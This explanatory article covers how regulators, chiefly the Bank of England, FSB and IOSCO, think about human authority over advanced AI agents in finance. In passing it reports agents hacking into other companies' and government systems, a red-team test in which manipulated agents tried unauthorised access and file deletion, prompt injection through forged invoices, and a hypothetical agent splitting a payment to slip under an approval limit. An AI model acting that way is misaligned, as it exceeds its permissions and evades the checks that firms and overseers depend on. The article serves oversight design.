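# Keeping humans in authority over human-level and superhuman AI

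## What human authority over an AI system means

Human authority over an AI system is the recognised and effective power of people to set the system's goals and limits, approve or overrule its actions, withdraw its permissions and stop it. For most of the history of computing, nobody needed a theory of this authority because programs did what their programmers had written and people decided what to do with the results. That has changed because AI agents now plan and act through tools such as web browsers and payment systems with limited human direction, and because future systems may do intellectual work as well as skilled people or better. Engineers, lawyers and regulators now disagree about who should command such systems, by what means, and whether the commands would work.

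Financial regulators have worked out much of the practical detail of human authority over AI, because they already decide who may move other people's money and who is accountable when it goes missing. The Bank of England, the United Kingdom's central bank, sets interest rates and guards the stability of the British financial system. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how British financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for threats to the world financial system and recommend remedies, including practices for firms that use AI. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) sets standards for regulators of share and bond markets. One of its officials said on *IA talks AI*, a podcast for investment managers, that its roughly 130 members cover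 99% of global capital markets.

### Five powers, and whether they work

People can hold several kinds of authority over an AI agent that looks after a customer's savings. The customer, or the bank that supplies the agent, sets its goal, such as finding the best interest rate without locking the money away for more than a year. Approving an action is a narrower power. The agent proposes to move £10,000 to another bank, and nothing happens until the customer agrees. Overruling the agent means calling off something it has already chosen or begun, for instance by cancelling a transfer before the money leaves. The customer can also withdraw the agent's permissions, so that it can still make suggestions but can no longer touch the account. Finally, someone can stop the agent altogether.

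A person can have one of these powers without the others. Stopping the agent will not bring back £10,000 that it paid into a two-year account an hour ago. Different people usually hold these powers. A customer can cancel her own agent's access, but only the bank can switch the agent off for every customer, and the underlying AI model may belong to a developer in another country. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes a fully autonomous agent whose user can only read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch. If that agent makes a mistake, the user must either let the mistake continue or stop everything else the agent is doing as well.

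The power to stop one AI system is also much smaller than the power to stop the technology. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, reports that even the sceptics Mills heard from believe AI cannot now be "switched off". They meant AI as a whole, and a bank can still shut down a savings agent it runs.

All five powers can exist only on paper. A person has formal authority if they have the right to give a command, and effective authority if the command works. A dog's owner has the right to call it back in the park, but if the dog has seen a squirrel and keeps running, her authority is only formal.

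A person's command over an AI system can fail for several reasons. The person may never notice that a command is needed. Mills warns that human oversight weakens when reviewers have too much to check, lack the right information or rely too readily on the model's output. Feng and colleagues leave this problem open even for an off-switch, since the user needs monitoring tools good enough to show when to press it. The system may also fail to comply, or comply only after the damage is done. Or a firm may depend on the system so heavily that nobody there dares give the order. A legislature can create formal authority overnight by writing a rule, but effective authority takes trained staff, time to think and a tested off-switch.

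### Human-level and superhuman AI

Human-level AI matches skilled people across most cognitive work. Superhuman AI exceeds the best people, either in one field or in nearly all. The distinction matters because chess programs have been superhuman in one field for decades without threatening human authority.

Many writers use "artificial general intelligence" for AI close to the human level. Mills notes that some definitions focus on a wide range of economically valuable tasks, others on matching broad human capability, and others on a system's ability to improve itself. He does not assume that artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2030. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, writes that "artificial superintelligence" typically means intelligence surpassing "the sum of human intelligence", which is much more demanding than surpassing the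 best individual.

Neither threshold is sharp, because AI systems improve unevenly. They have gone furthest beyond people in mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. Each system worked without human help on a budget of $300 per problem, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems, and the other four systems scored zero. Even 3% exceeds the published record of human mathematicians, who had solved none of the 68. The test also reports how many problems the systems tried, which companies and users seldom did when they publicised AI solutions in the more famous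 announcements of 2026.

On ordinary office work, however, none of the six models that Hong (2026) tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. The test used real tasks from Epoch, the research institute that published it. Two of the six, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, were frontier models, among the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Both came out in November 2026, and they lead Epoch's own index of AI capability. One institute's tasks are a small sample of the world's work, but they are work that somebody needed done.

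Consistency is a further gap, and an expensive one in finance. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI's own figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who claims that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Mowshowitz grants that it solves extremely hard problems but complains that it often fails to work out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, but if he is right, a system can be superhuman in a field and still be bad at taking instructions, which human authority over it depends on.

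A person's ability to supervise an AI system varies from task to task. A bank employee may spot an AI agent's mistake in a customer's address but have no way to check the mathematics in its risk model. Mills concludes that capability can matter well before it reaches any general threshold, because it may be advancing faster than firms, supervisors and policymakers can respond.

### In control, in the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

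On 25 May 2026 IOSCO published a *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets*. The toolkit is not binding. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) describes a set of practical, non-prescriptive tools for supervisors, which apply to every type of AI system from older machine learning to agents. IOSCO suggests that supervisors judge the risk of a system by its nature and complexity, the harm it could do to clients and markets, and the level of human oversight. It distinguishes four degrees of oversight, which a legal bulletin on Mondaq sets out.

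With a human in control, the system can only make recommendations, which a person can use or ignore. With a human in the loop, it can act only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person disapproves. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human involvement.

Whether a person is "in" or "on" the loop determines what happens when she does nothing. Suppose the savings agent finds a better account on Monday, while the customer is away on holiday. If she is in the loop, her money stays where it is. If she is on the loop, the agent might announce a transfer for Tuesday and make it when she doesn't object. She has almost the same formal power to refuse in both cases, and its practical value depends on whether she reads her messages. The difference is larger for a firm with thousands of decisions a day, because an objection is useful only if a person finds the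 relevant decision in time. According to the Mondaq bulletin, IOSCO's underlying test is whether a human would detect a problem and be able to resolve it before harm arises.

A firm can fail that test even when a person approves every action. That person has little more than formal authority if they lack the ability to oversee the system and don't know its design and limits. IOSCO wants firms to consider whether overseers have both the ability and the knowledge. It also notes that overseers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it, and that some processes may be beyond their capacity to oversee.

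### Five roles for the person

IOSCO's four degrees classify how a system acts on a particular output. Feng and colleagues, at the University of Washington, describe the whole working relationship between an agent and its user. They name five levels of autonomy after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Such scales are older than modern AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines. The levels of driving automation are another scale of this kind. Mills used the five roles in his review and illustrated them with examples from retail finance. Several concern savings because, by his figures, £300bn sits in low-interest accounts in the UK and few people switch.

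Suppose a customer has £10,000 in one of those accounts. As an operator, she does the work herself and uses AI as a tool. She asks it to summarise the terms of a savings product, then reads the summary, picks a bank and fills in the form.

As a collaborator, she builds the plan with the AI. It compares products, she strikes out those that charge for early withdrawal, and it compares the rest. According to Feng and colleagues, a collaborator can edit the plan directly and take over the agent's share of the work at any time.

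When she becomes a consultant, the AI takes the initiative. It draws up a plan for switching accounts and asks for her preferences, such as whether she will need the money before the summer. She can pause it and request changes, but she may be unable to take control or correct its work herself, in which case her power to overrule the AI depends on whether it can and will follow her messages.

As an approver, the customer authorises the transfer after the AI has chosen the account, completed the application and prepared the transfer. In Mills's example, the switch uses open banking, which lets customers give other firms access to their bank accounts. She can still refuse, but she won't have seen the accounts the AI rejected unless she looks for them.

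As an observer, she sets limits once. The AI then moves her money between providers whenever it finds a better rate, and she reads the log afterwards. Mills gives observers more control than Feng and colleagues do. His observers set boundaries in advance and intervene when a system crosses them, while theirs can only switch the system off. Two firms could therefore both call their customers "observers" and give them quite different powers.

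"Consultant" is more likely to mislead. Feng and colleagues use it for the user, whom the agent asks for advice. In an older scale, which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares with theirs, the consultant is the AI, which responds only when a human invokes it. Mills is inconsistent, describing the AI in one place as recommending while the human decides, and in another as leading while the human gives guidance. A contract or rule that used the word without saying who consults whom would leave it unclear whether the human or the AI makes the decision.

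An "approver" may be "in the loop" for only some of an agent's actions. In Feng and colleagues' example, the user lists beforehand the actions that need her approval, and the agent decides nearly everything else. How much she controls therefore depends heavily on who wrote the list. Feng and colleagues admit that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential, and that approval can become rubber-stamping. They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. An AI system could then be the approver, and an outsider could infer nothing about human authority from the level.

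Feng and colleagues' central claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while one that only does calculations has high autonomy if it runs all day unwatched. If this is right, engineering does not force people to give up power as systems improve. Firms may still choose to leave people out when an agent works faster without them. Feng and colleagues also concede a case for leaving the user out when the material is too complex for her to follow, because her interventions may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

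One proposal is for an outside body to test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate. The developer would have to apply again if the agent were given a new tool or moved to a new working environment. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually add human help until it passed. But an agent may fail alone because it lacks the skill or because its designers made it wait for permission, and only the second reason is evidence about authority. Testers would have to read the records of each run to tell which it was.

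Most retail financial firms still keep people near the bottom of the scale, as operators and collaborators, with coding agents the main exception. Mills expects that to change, partly because agents can work alone for longer. He cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models. By its measure, the length of software task that a model could complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, based on how long a person would need for the task. His consumer research found that one in five British adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. He does not expect every service to reach the top of the scale, and he doubts that full autonomy would be compatible with current regulation or acceptable to the British public.

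## The financial regulator's argument: society must keep control

Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board, fears that society could lose the ability to govern the most capable AI systems, a worry that goes well beyond retail finance. He made his case in a letter to G20 finance ministers and central bankers at the end of August 2026, an article on the Bank's website on 30 September, and an interview with the news site Politico in late November.

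### From cyberattacks to control

Bailey sounded more relaxed about AI in October 2025, when he called for an open-minded approach and told "alarmists" to help solve its problems, according to MLex's *BOE's Bailey calls for 'pragmatic' approach to AI* (2025). His tone changed in April 2026, after Anthropic, a leading AI developer, revealed a model that could pose major cybersecurity dangers. He said central banks and regulators had to understand its implications quickly, according to Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026). That July, in *Letter from the Governor to the Daily Mail*, Bailey (2026) agreed with the writer Connor Axiotes that frontier AI could seriously raise the risk of cyberattacks, but called Axiotes's claim that the Bank's defences were unsophisticated "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous".

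The letter to the G20 followed on 28 August, three days before ministers met in Asheville, North Carolina (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). Bailey (2026), in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, listed AI among his worries, alongside fragile government bond markets, weaknesses in private credit and stretched asset prices. He described frontier models as increasingly autonomous and increasingly good at solving problems. He warned that they could change the speed, scale and economics of cyberattacks, and so undermine confidence across whole markets. One reason he gave, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, is that financial firms depend on a small number of outside suppliers.

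Bailey asked governments and regulators to support the safe release and deployment of models, and asked financial firms to make sure that they and their critical suppliers could recover from an attack. The FSB (2026) also warned that investors' optimism about AI, combined with heavy borrowing and high valuations, could worsen a future market fall.

Most of this concerns people who use AI as a weapon. A criminal who uses an AI model to break into a bank may have complete authority over the model, so making it more obedient would not protect the bank's customers. The bank needs better security. The other danger is that people lose authority over the AI itself. In July, before Bailey wrote, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The National (2026) noted that Bailey did not address it directly.

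Bailey addressed control directly in the September article, *Frontier AI and the question of governance*, which Ingham (2026) quotes at length in *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*. Bailey writes that the most advanced models are improving themselves through "recursive learning". Unless people can intervene effectively, he says, this resembles "a closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". He thinks a sufficiently powerful system in such a loop could leave society less able to oversee it or step in, and that the question of control becomes more important as capability grows.

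"Recursive learning" could mean two things. One is that a model trains on its own outputs. Bailey told Politico that models now do this as well as learning from the good, the bad and the ugly in human behaviour, according to Lebanon24's *مثل تربية الأطفال... رئيس بنك إنكلترا يدعو إلى وضع حدود للذكاء الاصطناعي*. A model trained this way may repeat its own mistakes, but people can still choose the data and decide when to train it.

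The more worrying meaning is that AI does the research that produces the next model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, addressed this in a letter to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs, and Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute wrote that AI companies already use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development, but that it is highly uncertain whether AI could ever build more capable AI without any human involvement. So Bailey's closed loop is better read as a warning about where development may lead than as a description of how companies work now.

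Bailey speaks of "frontier" and self-improving models. The terms "human-level" and "superhuman" do not appear in press quotations from the article or press accounts of the interview. His argument doesn't depend on AI reaching either level, so he doesn't need to forecast when artificial general intelligence will arrive. A system that is worse than a good accountant at accounting could still be hard to stop if it ran inside thousands of firms.

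### The argument, premise by premise

Bailey's letter, article and interview can be put together as one argument:

1. Frontier models are becoming more capable and more autonomous.
2. Nobody can fully predict how they will behave.
3. A failure in one firm can spread to other firms and across borders.
4. Society ought to keep the ability to govern these systems.
5. People therefore need tested knowledge of the systems, and credible points at which to intervene, before harm occurs.

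The first three premises are empirical. The fourth is a value judgement, and the fifth is the conclusion.

The evidence that AI capability is rising, including METR's measurements of software tasks, is strong. But designers choose how much autonomy to give an agent, as Feng and colleagues argue, so a regulator who could do nothing about rising capability could still tell a bank to make its agents ask permission.

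Bailey states the second premise bluntly: "Models will behave unexpectedly." He had recent examples to draw on. The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) reports OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their own agents hacked into other companies' systems. Ingham reports that OpenAI had also admitted its agents entered Australian government systems without authorisation. These cases show that models do behave unexpectedly, but we can't tell how often unless the companies also publish how many times their agents did similar work without misbehaving.

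For the third premise, suppose that forty banks rent computing power from the same supplier. One flaw in the supplier's software would expose all forty, wherever they are. On the day of Bailey's article, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, said that linked weaknesses had become more likely to cause real damage, and it named AI among the threats.

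But the evidence of actual harm still mostly concerns attackers who use AI. In late November a cyberattack forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline, and Burnham told MPs that the government was treating it as AI-enabled. He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown of the reports and that investigators had not established who was responsible for the attack. Organisations may also report more AI-assisted attacks because they have started looking for them. Even if all the reports are accurate, they support Bailey's fear of contagion but don't show that any system had escaped its owner's control.

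No measurement could settle the fourth premise. Someone could accept the first three and still ask why people should stay in charge of payments if an AI system makes fewer mistakes. Bailey's interview offers a practical answer. He said that AI must be under human control and that people need to trust it, which requires more openness about what it does and how it works, according to Sabah's *BoE'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026). He also wants AI to succeed, because it could raise productivity and welfare. On this view, human control is needed partly so that the public will accept AI.

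In the article, Bailey goes beyond public acceptance and writes that the challenge is to ensure that, as systems become more capable, "society retains the capacity to govern them". One argument for keeping that capacity is that it works as insurance. People who keep the power to intervene lose some speed and money if the AI turns out to be reliable, but if they give up that power and the AI turns out to be unreliable, they may have no way to correct the mistake. This argument holds even if the AI is better than people at the job, although it is weaker when human interference would itself cause serious errors.

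The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumptions that tests can reveal enough and that intervention will work when someone tries it. Bailey recognizes the second problem, since he wants testing to ensure that intervention is "both possible and effective". This is close to the distinction between formal and effective authority, because a bank may have every right to switch off a system but find that doing so also stops its payments.

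AISI is less confident about the tools. It wrote to Burnham that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. People could then learn from tests that they can't control a system, but not how to control it. This would still be worth knowing, as long as somebody had the power to block the system's release.

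### Testing first, rules perhaps later

Bailey proposes testing models before and after deployment, then learning from incidents and near misses, then establishing points of intervention, and perhaps writing formal regulation later. To see how these steps connect, suppose a bank wants an AI agent to approve payments to its suppliers.

Before the agent handles real money, testers send it forged invoices and emails that contain hidden instructions to pay a stranger. They also check whether an employee can cancel a payment in time. The bank repeats the tests after deployment, because earlier results may no longer apply once the developer updates the model or the bank connects it to new tools, such as the payroll system.

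Then the agent splits a £50,000 payment into five smaller ones, each just below the limit above which a manager must sign. A clerk notices and cancels them. The bank has lost nothing, but it has learned that the agent tries to get around the limit. If it shares the discovery, other banks that use the same model can look for the same behaviour.

The near miss also shows where people need to be able to step in. The bank might hold all linked payments until someone has looked at them. Other ways to intervene include kill switches, which halt one system, and circuit breakers, which halt a whole market. Once several banks have found that a control works, a regulator can require everyone to use it.

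Denton (2025) had already suggested where some of these points might be. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, Denton argued that the financial system could provide "reversible chokepoints" for monitoring and controlling AI agents. If an agent has to pay for computing power, for instance, the payment system's operator could refuse the payment, then restore access if the refusal turns out to be a mistake. The method would be much less effective against an agent that steals what it needs.

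Bailey's preference for testing is natural for a bank supervisor. The Bank of England tests large banks against an imaginary recession, with unemployment rising and house prices falling, to check whether they would have enough capital to survive and keep lending. It can do this without knowing when the next recession will arrive or what will cause it. Banks also pay specialists to attack their computer systems and report what they find. Both exercises reveal weaknesses while there is time to repair them, without predicting the future.

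Supervisors also have reason to distrust rules written too early. Before the 2008 financial crisis, international rules let banks hold very little capital against highly rated mortgage securities. When many of those securities collapsed, banks that had followed the rules lacked enough capital to cover the losses. An AI rule written around the dangers of 2026 could go wrong in the same way if firms take it as permission to stop thinking about certain risks.

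However, the comparison with banking has a weakness, because the Bank of England has its legal powers before a stress test begins. If a British bank does badly, the Bank can make it raise capital and, in the worst case, take away its permission to operate. Bailey proposes the opposite order for AI, with testing before legal powers. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister has "asked" AI companies to be transparent and has offered them AISI's help with evaluating their models. Companies might decline that help, as a bank might if its stress test were optional.

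Testing can work without regulation when the developer acts on the result. On the same day as Bailey's article, Ingham's magazine reported that OpenAI had pulled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after it fell short on safety. Bailey wants this kind of intervention, made before the public has the model. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and a company under more commercial pressure might have decided differently.

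Bailey treats unexpected failures as "evidence of why testing is necessary", rather than as proof that testing doesn't work. That is right when the failure happens in a laboratory. But if a model passes its tests and then does something dangerous in a bank, the people who designed the tests should have to explain why they missed it, because otherwise every result, good or bad, would count in favour of more testing.

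### The objection that waiting is too slow

*The National* set Bailey's article beside the views of specialists in military AI, who were not replying to him but disagreed with waiting for a clearer understanding. Matt Mahmoudi, a Cambridge academic who advises Amnesty International, told a meeting at the Labour Party conference that talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. He pointed to Israeli targeting systems in Gaza and called for legally binding international rules to protect civilians from autonomous weapons. According to *The National*, Israeli personnel at times took only 20 seconds to verify a target before a strike. Alexi Drew, of the consultancy Penumbra Analysis, said that attempts to regulate autonomous weapons were already struggling to catch up.

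Bailey's article partly answers his critics. He writes that testing is neither "an alternative to future regulation" nor "a complete solution", and that a more formal framework "may well emerge" over time. He disagrees with them about what should come first, writing that regulation is "not, in my view, the right place to start". The newspaper's headline, which describes testing as "trumping" regulation, makes him sound more hostile to new law than he is.

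Testing first is reasonable when early failures are small and people can undo them, but much less so when they are lethal. The bank with the payment-splitting agent can learn from near misses because the clerk can cancel the payments. An air strike that hits a family's house is irreversible.

This is a problem for Bailey, because the danger he describes belongs partly to the second group. If a self-improving system gradually reduces society's ability to intervene, each incident may leave people less able to act on what they have learned. Bailey sees the need for speed, and writes that central banks must engage "before the risks become more difficult to contain", but he starts with the step that takes the longest to produce a binding limit. A government could meet the objection without writing a full set of rules. It could first give itself the legal power to inspect a model and hold back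 its release, then use the tests to decide when to exercise that power.

In the Politico interview, Bailey moved slightly closer to his critics. He said that it is up to lawmakers to set limits on how people use AI, Sabah reports, although he still thought that regulation might come later. He compared the task to bringing up children, who need the chance to do things but need some boundaries. The comparison is sensible, but it may support earlier regulation than he intended, because parents tell a toddler to stay out of the road without waiting for a record of near misses.

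### The G20 agenda and Washington's refusal

Bailey wants countries to test new models together and to have access to the most advanced ones, and he intends to press for this as chair of the FSB, according to Lebanon24. The Bank issued a new warning about frontier AI in the same week as the interview, and Bailey repeated his call for cooperation on testing, as Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* (2026) reports. His timing is good because Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States in December 2026.

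On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister, that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, which is close to Bailey's conclusion. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should have reason to believe AI does good. AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami later in December.

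The leaders' summit that would adopt the compact takes place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham told MPs that this would be too late to agree safeguards, but the diplomats expect little sooner, according to a Politico analysis reported in Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. The Miami meeting will probably have no separate session on AI, because the war in Ukraine will dominate it. Jonathan Black, a former G20 negotiator for British prime ministers, expects a speech there and detailed talks only in 2027.

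The four principles are also thin so far. Burnham and his team were still working on them the weekend before he announced them, and Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said they need a great deal of work. Some British officials favour two stages. Countries would first agree technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, then attempt a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

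President Trump has already rejected any global oversight of the big American companies that lead AI development, as Lebanon24 and Mediafax's *Șeful Băncii Angliei, avertisment cu privire la Inteligența Artificială* report in their accounts of Bailey's interview. His administration prefers the voluntary standards he agreed with AI executives at the White House in September. At the start of December 2026, there was no sign that Britain had changed his mind.

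The refusal damages Bailey's plan for intervention more than his plan for testing. Testing may survive because American companies can open their models to foreign experts without a treaty, and some of their leaders want outside scrutiny. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed testing, auditing and independent evaluators in an essay in November, as IBTimes UK notes. Intervention is harder because, although a British regulator could order a British bank to stop using an American model that had failed its tests, it could not stop the developer from selling the model elsewhere or using it to build the next one.

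## A person must approve consequential actions

Bailey wants credible points at which people can intervene. The simplest way to create one is to require a person's approval before an AI system makes a payment, refuses a loan or deletes a file. Long before banks had AI agents, they let one employee prepare a large payment but required a second to release it.

### The case for asking first

The best argument for approval is that it comes before the harm. A fine or lawsuit may discourage the next mistake, but it won't recover money that a fraudster has already withdrawn. Timing matters more with agents because they work so fast. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published draft guidance for financial firms, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). According to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in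 finance* (2026), the FSB warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" and that agents could depart from a firm's intentions before staff noticed or could step in. Stephen T, who answered the consultation as a private individual, quotes the FSB's admission that overriding an agent's actions or repairing the results "can be difficult or impossible".

DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes an FSB case study in which testers at a large life insurer found that they could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems without authorisation. One agent tried to delete data files. An employee who had to approve the deletion would probably have refused, but she gets that chance only if the agent cannot delete files by itself. Telling the agent to ask first is a much weaker safeguard, because an agent that someone has tricked may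 ignore the instruction. For payments, the FSB draft suggests the stronger safeguard of restricting agents' direct access to payment systems and requiring a person to carry out the transaction.

Approving an action can also be much easier than understanding the AI that proposed it. A clerk checking an invoice can call the supplier to ask whether its bank account has really changed, without knowing how a neural network works. This advantage shrinks as the work becomes harder for a person to judge, but a great deal of office work is still this easy to check.

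Requiring approval also keeps a customer's consent real. Suppose she tells her savings agent in January to find the best interest rate, and in March it chooses a bank she has never heard of, which will hold her money for two years. She agreed to the search, but it would be hard to claim that she agreed to this account. If the agent asks again and shows her the bank's name and the withdrawal terms, she can decide about the specific account. This works only if she reads them, and if the agent asks forty times a week, she will probably approve without reading, as people often do with website cookie notices.

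An approval also leaves a record. If a supplier complains that £50,000 never arrived, the bank can see who released the payment, when, and what was on her screen. That may help the supplier get its money and protect an honest employee who was shown a forged invoice. Refusals are also useful evidence. The FSB suggests that firms track when people override an AI's recommendations and look for patterns, which might reveal that an agent keeps misreading invoices in foreign currencies. However, the record proves only that someone pressed a button, and a firm could use it to blame a clerk for a decision she had ten seconds to make.

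Human approval takes time, and delay can be harmful. A bank that waits for a person before it blocks a stolen card may lose the money it is trying to protect. In the FSB's draft, human approval of every decision is only one option, for work where accuracy matters more than speed, such as approving a health insurance claim. A firm that wants the benefits of approval without too much delay has to decide which actions are consequential.

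### The FSB's triggers

The final version of the guidance, which the FSB published on 15 October 2026, asks firms to make that decision in advance by setting clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A trigger is a condition, such as the size of a payment, that makes the agent stop and wait. The FSB's June draft had already suggested that firms could require approval for high-risk actions and for steps outside the task a human originally set. For transactions above a certain value, they could require approval from one or two people. The draft named no value, which is sensible because a £10,000 payment matters far more to a small credit union than to an international bank.

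A bank whose agent pays suppliers might require a person's approval when the supplier is new, when the supplier's bank details have changed, or when payments to that supplier pass £10,000 in a week. Checking the weekly total would catch an agent that splits its payments to stay under a limit.

InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) lists five factors from the final version of this practice that determine how closely people should watch an AI system: the materiality and risk of its use, and the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The same five appear in the draft. Materiality is roughly how much the use matters to the firm, which is different from risk. An agent that orders stationery is immaterial to a bank's business, but it may be dangerous if it holds a password to the payment system. An agent that tells customers when a branch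 opens needs only occasional checks, whereas one that turns down mortgages for reasons nobody can explain needs much closer attention. The draft contains no formula for combining the factors, so two banks with the same agent could reasonably set different triggers for human approval, and a bank in a hurry could set too few.

The FSB draft and IOSCO define a human "on the loop" differently. IOSCO's can object to any action, whereas the FSB's intervenes periodically or only where necessary. The draft's example is a chatbot that answers routine questions alone and alerts an employee when a customer sounds frustrated. Nobody gets a chance to object to its other answers. A bank that promises its regulator a human on the loop should therefore say which definition it means. The draft also lets firms move an agent between forms of oversight when its performance changes, so a bank could go back to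 approving every payment if errors rose.

The FSB wants overseers to have enough ability, authority and incentive to intervene, so that approval is more than a formality. Incentive is probably the easiest of these to neglect. A bank that pays reviewers by the number of payments they clear gives them a reason to approve bad ones. The FSB suggests rewarding the quality of their decisions instead, and investigating cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. A perfect approval record is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the agent is excellent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. The bank could find out which by adding a few fake bad payments to the queue, much as airports add images of weapons to X-ray scans to test their screeners.

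Between June and October the FSB strengthened its advice on agents, citing comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in the technology and its distinct risks. It now says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, CNA reports. It also dropped the draft's suggestion that firms adapt their human resources controls as agents spread and treat the agents as "synthetic employees". In the final version, it instead tells firms that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways.

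An agent, like a new employee, needs an identity, limited permissions and someone to check its work. But treating agents like employees could lead a bank to trust them for the wrong reasons. A clerk who has paid invoices correctly for five years deserves a higher approval limit because she is unlikely to change much from one day to the next. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the FSB's warning that an agent's actions and capabilities can change, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. If a bank raises an agent's limit after a good year, it should lower the limit again when the developer updates the model, at least until the bank has repeated its tests. Copies of an agent can also make the same mistake in every branch at once, which rarely happens with employees.

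No bank has to follow this advice. The FSB cannot make binding rules, and it called the draft a "menu" that sets no international standard. DIGIT notes that the final practices are voluntary too. The Global Financial Markets Association, an industry body, welcomed the draft (GFMA, July 2026), but Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, argued that firms with a commercial reason to move fast would choose from the menu themselves, so that the guidance "risks becoming a document that validates whatever an institution was already doing".

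The law firm Skadden expects the guidance to have more effect than that. Its *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) says the practices consolidate what major regulators increasingly expect and are likely to influence supervisors. A supervisor could ask a bank to produce its list of triggers and explain why new suppliers aren't on it. Such requests would give the guidance some force without a new law, but only where supervisors make them.

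The guidance also has a narrower purpose than Bailey's argument. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the draft to address the risks of frontier models, although some of the practices would help. Triggers suit a bank whose agent generally follows instructions and needs to know when to stop. They offer less protection against an agent that looks for ways around them, unless something outside the agent, such as the payment system, blocks the action until a person approves it.

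British firms seem to be keeping people involved for now. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that humans made and carried out. These firms may not be typical of the whole sector.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

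Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, but it does not apply yet. These systems include those that judge creditworthiness, sort job applications or grade exams, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. For example, the article would cover a bank's system that scores loan applicants and recommends turning down a nurse who wants to borrow £8,000.

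The first three paragraphs of the article mostly concern the developer, which must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The developer can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the bank to carry out, or do both. For example, it might add a screen that shows which facts lowered the nurse's score, and tell the bank to have a loan officer look at borderline cases.

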